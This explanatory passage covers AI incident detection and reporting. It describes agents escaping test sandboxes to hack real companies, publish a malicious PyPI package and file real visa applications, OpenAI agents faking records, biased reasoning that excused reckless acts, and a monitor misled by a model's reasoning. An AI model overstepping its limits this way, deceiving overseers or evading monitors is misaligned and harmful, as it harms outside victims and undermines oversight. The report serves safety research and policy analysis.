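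OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The three former employees fear that the company will use the firings to justify giving external auditors less access. They also say current staff are afraid to speak up. If so, this could weaken the new rules for stopping runs, because a few employees may again notice the next early sign before any monitor does.

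## What searches of millions of conversations and test runs find

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records to see whether its models had done anything similar. It found that they had, and that nobody at the company had noticed. AI companies record an enormous number of test runs and conversations, so when somebody recognises a new hazard, they can search past records for it. The records also include runs in which nothing went wrong, which investigators need to calculate how often the hazard occurs.

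### Searching more records than anyone can read

Reading nine million transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 375 years of full-time work. Developers therefore search in stages. A filter that needs little computing power checks every transcript and keeps a small share, such as those that contain a web address. A more capable model reads these, and people read the cases it flags.

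The table follows an invented search of 10 million records, 100 of which contain the behaviour that the developer is looking for.

| Stage | Real cases left | Other records left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 100 | about 10 million |
| The filter keeps 88% of real cases and 2% of the rest | 88 | 200,000 |
| The model keeps 90% of real cases and 0.1% of the rest | 79 | 200 |
| People keep 95% of real cases and 5% of the rest | 75 | 10 |

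People have to read only about 280 records, but the search misses a quarter of the real cases, even though no single stage misses more than 12%.

The filter misses relevant records of kinds its designers did not think to describe. They can estimate how many it misses by running an unfiltered sample through the later stages. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this with 5,000 conversations in *Who's in Charge?* and found that their filter had dropped about 12% of those the full analysis classified as relevant.

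The second-stage model can misjudge transcripts, and a persuasive one may mislead it. People make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so models kept training in them for longer than they should have.

Someone also has to decide which records to search in the first place. Anthropic's first search went wrong at this point.

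### Anthropic's searches of July to September 2026

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. All three incidents came from exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open in environments that an outside firm, Irregular, had built.

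In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional company's, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

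On 2 September Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents. By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a week later, explains that the first review used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, partly for speed, and that the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation of the incidents by METR.

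In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also found a route to the internet, took administrator control of a stranger's system and read one person's private information.

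Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to hacking and records of training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

In August, the work of preparing files for an independent review exposed an incident from January. The search of 481 million transcripts came afterwards, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the search took until August to find the incident. An independent review can therefore help uncover incidents before the reviewers have read anything.

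Finding all four incidents again is only modest evidence that the large search was thorough. Anthropic had already studied the four when it designed the search, so they were not a fair sample of such incidents. Even if they had been, finding four out of four would show, with 95% confidence, only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. The company could learn more by having Claude read a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside.

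The search also covered only Anthropic's records, so other testers have to check their own. METR's initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside the tests (METR, 2026).

These searches mostly found harm that had already happened, although the victims did not know about it. A separate scan of Anthropic's recent internal tests came closer to finding a hazard before it caused harm. It found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of without compromising any outside system, and Anthropic began to fix them.

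### One failure, several rates

Seven test runs were involved in the four incidents. How rare that makes the failure depends on what the seven are divided by.

| Exposure | Runs with the failure | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the first review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts that the wide search flagged | 7 of 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wide search | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

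The failure looks nearly 3,000 times rarer in the last row than in the first, although the models did the same things. The rows are not quite comparable because the wide search counted the logs of subagents (agents given part of another agent's work), so one run could produce several transcripts.

Most of the 481 million transcripts could not have contained this failure. A model solving algebra problems in a sealed environment, for example, cannot attack a company. The failure required an open connection and a task that told the model to hack something. In three of the four incidents, the model had also failed to reach or break into its intended target. The best denominator for the failure rate would be the number of runs that met all these conditions. The 141,006 runs come closest, but that figure includes runs in which Claude only might have had access and leaves out the set that the agent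 missed.

Anthropic later recreated the conditions in a simulation, with a hacking task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, the results suggest that the failure was rare mainly because the conditions for it were rare. A company that gave many more agents impossible tasks and open connections might have many more incidents with the same models.

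### Why Anthropic revised its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been told they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to think that what they found was a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

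The change came mostly from experiments on the Mythos 5 run. During the run, the model clearly recognised evidence that it was on the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. Researchers then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently once it had committed to a plan.

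Researchers also restarted the run just before the model decided to publish the malicious package, and added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, and 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns after reading it.

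Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Opus 4.7 had a different problem from Mythos 5. It knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack, and it stopped when it was given clear notice that it did not.

The July report had also described it as somewhat reassuring that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own. When researchers replayed the moment it stopped, the model stopped again only about 5% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

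One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was doing, and flagged nothing when given the actions alone. It would therefore be sensible to run the monitor on each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and accept the extra false alarms.

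Anthropic had described biased reasoning in earlier reports on its models, but before these incidents it had not tracked such reasoning closely or measured it across training runs. It then searched past training for cases in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one group of computer tasks, the rate for Mythos 5 was 0.65% early in training, far higher than for any other model Anthropic checked. By late in training it had fallen to 0.14%, below the 0.21% for Opus 5, even though Opus 5 behaved much better in the simulated hacking task. The early rate looks like a missed warning, but a developer comparing the late rates would have been more worried about Opus 5.

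Alignment tests gave another faint sign before release. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chose the one its staff found more usable, although it did slightly worse on these tests. The gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. The rejected version's training had included some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left them out of the chosen version's training.

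The statement in every prompt that Claude had no internet access was the most useful sign, and a much simpler one. Leveson wants engineers to write down and check assumptions like this. An engineer could have checked it before any failure by trying to open a web page from inside the test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and has built a classifier that ends a test if a model unexpectedly gets online.

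### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

Companies can search ordinary conversations in much the same way, but the signs are harder to define than a web address. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed three kinds of distress or dependence. The third column uses the figure of more than 800 million weekly users at the time, from TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

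| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers cannot be added together.

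OpenAI made these estimates while improving ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, about six months after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Its staff defined each problem and began to measure it, then had outside mental health experts review the definitions. The staff also wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like and how the model should respond. They chose psychosis and mania because these are relatively common emergencies with severe symptoms, so OpenAI was counting dangers that people already recognised.

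The estimates depend heavily on the classifier's accuracy, which OpenAI did not publish. It reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether the model's replies were good, not whether users showed signs of illness. OpenAI also acknowledged that finding a useful share of such rare conversations means accepting some false positives.

A small change in the false-alarm rate could make a large difference to the estimate, even between two classifiers that would both look excellent in an ordinary test. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the users who really show signs of psychosis or mania, and flags 0.07% of all users. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, the true share is about 0.075%, or 600,000 people. If it wrongly flags 5 in 10,000, the true share is about 0.025%, or 200,000.

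Even if exact, the figures are better understood as the number of vulnerable people a bad model could affect than as the number ChatGPT has harmed. Some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and a distressed person may get a helpful reply. Estimating harm would also require knowing how often vulnerable people get bad replies. OpenAI reported how much rarer such replies had become, but not how common they had been.

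OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as it improved its definitions and methods, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. An apparent rise or fall could therefore come from a new definition.

### Disempowering conversations

Anthropic's study of disempowerment was less closely tied to any particular failure. Sharma and colleagues were responding both to a theoretical worry that people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over more of society's work, and to reports of users who had become dependent on chatbots or developed delusions. They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to moral judgements that were not really their own, or to actions against their values.

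The researchers first had a model summarise conversations for anything relevant to users' power and independence. They then grouped the summaries and used these groups and their own reasoning to define the categories of signs. This is a way to look for hazards that nobody has yet listed, although the researchers still had to decide that empowerment was worth looking at.

They then took 1,499,397 random conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered these down to 110,233, about 7%, and a larger one rated each from "none" to "severe" in every category. The most common severe category was "reality distortion potential", at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's belief that government agents were following them. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

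The rate varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall without any improvement in its relationship advice.

These ratings measure the potential for harm, whether or not any harm followed. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and often acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had done something that went against their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, since people may not realise what has happened or may not come back to tell Claude.

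To check the model's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The two ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. That is reasonable agreement, although coming within one level is not very demanding on a four-level scale. The severe cases of reality distortion amount to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the filter, so a false-alarm rate of 1% could account for all of them. A check of 50 conversations is too small to rule that out, because even if it found no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 6% by the rule of three.

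It is unlikely that all the severe cases were false alarms, because the summaries describe detailed and consistent patterns. But nobody could check by reading the flagged conversations. The researchers used a tool from *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which was designed to reveal patterns of use without anyone seeing the raw conversations. This protects users' privacy but rules out human review, the last stage of the search. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

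The study also tested four possible warning signs: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state. The more severe any of these was, the more often a conversation tended to have the potential for disempowerment. Among conversations with that potential, those with a more severe warning sign also tended to show more evidence of actual harm. With this many conversations, researchers can compare people who show a warning sign with people who don't, which they can't do with a handful of disasters.

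It is not yet clear that these signs are leading indicators. The same model rated the signs and the harm from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation might have scored highly on both. The study also looked at each conversation separately. Researchers would have to follow the same users over months to find out whether attachment comes before harm.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, different people were giving ratings, or users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

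Users gave the potentially disempowering conversations more approval than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many said they regretted it. But approval was still above average where users had come to hold false beliefs, so a company that waited for those users to complain might never learn that anything was wrong.

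## What public incident counts can show, and what goes unreported

An AI company can search its own records and count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Everyone else relies on news stories, official reports and whatever the companies disclose. Public databases collect these accounts, and their totals have risen fast. But the totals don't show how much people used AI, and they leave out unreported events.

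### What the databases contain

Editors at the AI Incident Database decide which submitted events to include. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. On 21 September 2026, the newest entry on the database's home page was incident 1,697, though the numbering is only a rough guide to the total.

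The OECD's monitor uses software to pick incidents out of news stories in many languages, so its figures are higher. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. By early December 2026 the OECD had listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in all.

These totals mix very different events. Of the five incidents on the AI Incident Database's home page that September day, two involved police officers who used licence-plate readers to track a lover or an estranged wife. In the others, an AI note-taking tool falsely recorded that a patient used psychedelic mushrooms, a man allegedly made sexual deepfakes of a former neighbour, and an attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three small children. All five may belong in an archive of harm, but their total does not show whether AI agents are getting harder to control.

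The mix of incidents also changes over time. According to TIME, reports of malicious AI use, particularly for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. The yearly total could therefore keep growing while some kinds of incident become rarer.

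### Use, risk and reporting

The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If reports about a chatbot double in a year, from 100 to 200, while its use triples, from 10 million conversations to 30 million, the risk per conversation could have risen or fallen, depending on the share of incidents that people reported each year. That share is usually unknown.

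| | Share reported | Actual incidents | Incidents per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20% | 500 | 50 |
| Year 2, same reporting | 20% | 1,000 | 33 |
| Year 2, twice the share reported | 40% | 500 | 17 |
| Year 2, half the share reported | 10% | 2,000 | 67 |

In all three cases, a newspaper could accurately report that incidents had doubled, but the risk per conversation would have fallen by a third in one case, fallen by two-thirds in another and risen by a third in the other.

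Robots and driverless cars were among the most prominent subjects in the AI Incident Database between 2015 and 2018. Coverage of driverless cars then kept growing, while coverage of robots fell sharply, probably because journalists had lost interest and not because robots had become safe.

The OECD tries to account for growth in AI use by comparing incidents with all the AI-related events that its software finds in the news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a presentation of its work, found that the number of incidents was rising but their share of those events was stable. According to the OECD's website, the share has fallen. Either result is a reason not to treat the raw count as proof of growing danger, but news coverage is a poor measure of how much AI is used. For example, a wave of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share of incidents even if no system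 had become safer.

### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Health agencies have the same trouble counting cases during an epidemic. Test results arrive late, the number of tests changes from week to week, and more people come forward when a disease is in the news. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the agencies' methods to AI. The team included McGregor, who introduced the AI Incident Database.

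One of three corrections to the counts accounts for reporting delay by estimating how many recent incidents have yet to appear. If a database usually receives 40% of a month's incidents within a month, and has 12 so far for last month, the eventual number is probably about 30. Delays can last years. In September 2026, one incident database added a story that a Kansas television station had published in October 2022.

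The correction for exposure divides the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven. The correction for media attention uses Google searches, where relevant, to estimate how much of a rise in reports comes from public interest, and removes that part. It could remove too much, because people also search for a danger when it is getting worse.

Abraham and colleagues then assign each kind of incident to one of six phases.

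| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and less severely |
| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild incidents, with working controls |

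A regulator could use the phases to decide where to send investigators. It might only monitor a rare kind of incident, but investigate at once if that kind began to increase rapidly. This would give early warning of growth, but only for harms that someone has already recorded. Abraham and colleagues caution that the lack of evidence in the first phase does not show that harms are absent.

### Checking the method on driverless cars

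California provides an unusual chance to check such a method. Companies that test driverless cars on its public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. They must also report the miles driven each year, and face penalties if they don't comply. Regulators therefore have records of both collisions and miles driven that don't depend on news coverage.

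Abraham and colleagues studied 75 driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database, covered by 565 reports between July 2014 and February 2025. Incidents took an average of 170 days to enter the record. The curve they fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of the average.

The database captured little of what the DMV recorded. It never listed more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. Shifting one series by a couple of months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

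The phases were no better. Abraham and colleagues classified each month twice, once from the database and once from the DMV's collisions, and the two answers matched in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced a match in 9.7%. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

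On this scale 1 is perfect agreement, so the statistical model had recovered almost nothing.

Much of the disagreement came from the 54% of compared months in which the database had no incident. The model put those months in the phase for harms that nobody has recorded, although companies were reporting collisions to the DMV every month. The two sources could therefore have agreed only in the other 46% of months. They agreed in about a third of those, compared with about a fifth expected by chance, which is still weak agreement.

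Abraham and colleagues also searched both series for turning points. They found five in the DMV's data and three in the database's, but only two coincided. The changes in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 appeared only in the DMV's data. The researchers think these changes probably reflect the pandemic and the suspension of operations at Cruise, a driverless-taxi company.

The raw number of incidents in the database was flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, accounts for the volume of incidents. But the data are sparse, and the decline may be due to chance. Even if the true rate had not changed, a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time. The figures give no reason to think the cars were getting more dangerous, but they are only weak evidence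 that the cars were getting safer.

The model's last classification, for February 2025, was "rapid expansion". Abraham and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of cars, but they define that phase as one in which incidents grow faster than use. The mileage data had stopped three months earlier, so the classification could reflect either more driving or more dangerous driving.

### What expert judgement added

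Abraham and colleagues then asked what a knowledgeable person could conclude from the same news reports without the DMV's figures. They left out Tesla's cars, because a human was supposed to be supervising them, and set aside a few small trials outside California. They searched the reports for changes in who was driving where.

Three events stood out. Waymo's first recorded incident, in February 2016, marked the arrival of driverless cars in California. An injury crash in June 2022 showed that Cruise had started to compete with Waymo. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and the company soon left the market. Two of the three coincided with turning points around the period of greatest measured risk.

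So a reader who knew the industry could explain the pattern when a model could not. But Abraham and colleagues worked out the explanation themselves, after comparing the database with the official record. A fairer test would give the news reports to experts who had never seen the DMV's data and ask them to identify the phases.

Abraham and colleagues also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. That is plausible in an industry where one bad crash can end a business, but the method could not detect a rise in risk per mile because the assumption rules one out. They accept that their reasoning identified changes in deployment and not in underlying risk.

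The assumption would be harder to defend for language models, because a company may replace a model every few months. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made a widely used model worse within days.

Deepfakes have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues counted how many programmers had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and gave older bookmarks less weight. After their corrections, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022, about a year before the surge in raw counts, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result held when they changed their settings. It could still be wrong if bookmarks are a poor guide to how many deepfakes people make, since a bookmark could come from a curious student or from a gang running thousands of scams.

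The AI Incident Database describes its record as only a fraction of what happens. Even so, its blog said in early 2026 that deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline said that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### Why the July breach fell below California's threshold

California has a reporting law for the most powerful AI models as well as for cars. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of these models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must report within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Large developers must also send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

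The law did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

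KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Most kinds of incident are reportable only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the breach did neither. The law's provision on models that deceive their developers did not apply either, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they faked some of their records.

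Legislators chose some of these limits deliberately. An earlier draft would have required companies to report hacking more broadly, but lawmakers narrowed the requirement to cases of physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks his previous bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

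The exclusion for evaluations has a sensible purpose, because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and a company that had to report each instance would have a reason to test less. But the exclusion makes little sense once an agent has left the test and entered another company's computers. A rule could exempt only misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment.

The public might not learn of even a reportable incident, because companies report to the state, not the public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A regulator that receives no reports cannot tell from that alone whether no incidents occurred, the only incidents fell below the reporting threshold, or companies failed to report them.

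In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models must notify regulators of serious incidents. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. But the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Other developers may therefore not learn of the lesson, much as United's warning about a mountain near Washington reached only its own pilots.

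New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act defines the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this definition misses dangers from smaller models that anyone can download. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. The developer of a downloadable model often cannot see how people use it, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the companies that deploy models as well as those that train them.

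### What the US government has asked for since October

Between May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. It was supposed to fill in a practice form, but that form failed to load, so the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what followed when Anthropic disclosed the case in October.

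The White House's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report such incidents at once and to repair any damage promptly. It put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way for them to do so. The next day, three federal agencies, responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

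The agencies' guidance has a much lower threshold than California's law. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits or oversight its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving don't count. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

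Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had an incident to report on 26 June, when its agents took administrator control of a shared service, as well as in July, when they reached Hugging Face. The visa applications would count too, although they did no obvious harm.

The guidance also recommends that companies keep logs that an agent cannot tamper with, preserve the evidence, work out the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. These steps would be useful even if a company never sent anyone a report. OpenAI, for example, erased the agents' first message board when it rebuilt the shared service, before it understood the cause of the outage. But the practices are voluntary, so the companies that follow them may be the ones that were already careful.

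### Incidents that nobody has found yet

Under SB 53, the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of it passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have made the company look for the incident any sooner.

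OpenAI has had similar delays. In October it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

OpenAI had already begun to report more than the law requires. In September it published six cases of models concealing mistakes, inventing data or acting without permission during training or evaluation, and promised to disclose such behaviour more systematically, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company had also asked the state to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards".

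Voluntary disclosure can make comparisons between companies misleading. When KQED wrote about the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping its limits. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers may have had cases they had not disclosed, and Meta later disclosed one. Ranking companies by disclosed incidents would make the most open ones look the worst, which would give the others a reason to stay silent.

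### GovAI's proposals and the case against them

GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, companies' own announcements, the victims and government testers. Official reporting systems, which exist for this purpose, did not bring them to light. The brief recommends that the rules should:

- cover near misses as well as harm
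- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

It also proposes that developers preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent's actions to their source, and plan how they will fix each failure. Regulators would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the industry.

These changes would have covered the July breach and might have covered some of the earlier signs, depending on how legislators defined a near miss. That definition also affects how much work reporting takes. Suppose a company runs 10 million agent tasks a year, and each report takes two hours to write. If 1 task in 10,000 produces a reportable near miss, the company has to write 1,000 reports, about a year's work for one person. If a lower threshold makes 1 task in 100 reportable, it has to write 100,000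 reports, a year's work for more than 100 people.

Someone has to read the incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists how to sort incident information among the choices the state still has to make. Nuclear regulators have detailed reactor models to help them decide which reports matter, but an AI regulator has nothing comparable and might miss its best warning among thousands of trivial ones.

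Regulators could ask for full reports only on serious cases and a regular count of the rest. Companies should also report the number of runs behind each count, just as California asks driverless-car companies for both collisions and miles. A regulator could then see whether agents were escaping in a larger share of runs or companies were simply running more agents. Companies that consider the number of runs a trade secret could give it to the regulator in confidence.

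Confidentiality is a harder problem for the serious cases. A candid report sets out what failed, when engineers noticed and which safeguards fell short. As Hoefer notes, this would help people prevent the next incident, but it would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect companies from some of the consequences of reporting early and honestly.

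A safe harbour that is too generous would let a company avoid responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it promptly. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose making some reports mandatory, adding a voluntary system for events outside the mandatory rules, and letting members of the public report too. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents. It could examine matters that OpenAI excluded from the July review, including what the company's staff knew in May and June.

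### How aviation protects people who report

The crash of TWA Flight 514 led to aviation's voluntary reporting system. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. NASA took over the system in 1976 and still runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons.

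The FAA agreed not to use the reports to punish people. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days will generally escape a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. If this protection had existed in 1974, TWA's pilots could have learned of United's near miss.

Voluntary reporting of near misses is good at revealing kinds of danger that nobody had listed. It cannot provide rates, because nobody knows what share of near misses people report, and a safety campaign can increase the number of reports without any change in the number of mistakes. Aviation therefore also needs mandatory accident reports and flight records. AI would likewise need compulsory counts to measure known hazards, alongside voluntary reports to discover new ones.

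Parts of the arrangement would transfer easily to AI. A body with no power to fine AI companies could collect reports from their staff, remove the names and warn other developers. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some people reasons to avoid reporting. They recommend making reporting easier and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

Pilots mainly fear the regulator, which can promise not to punish them, but an AI engineer may be more afraid of their employer. The employer could often guess who wrote an anonymous report about an unreleased model that only a few people had worked on. Engineers would therefore need legal protection against dismissal, which NASA's system does not provide.

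A flight crew usually knows when it has narrowly missed a mountain. AI agents that have come close to causing serious harm are unlikely to report it, and their developers have sometimes taken months to notice. A reporting system for AI would therefore have to include a duty to search for near misses.
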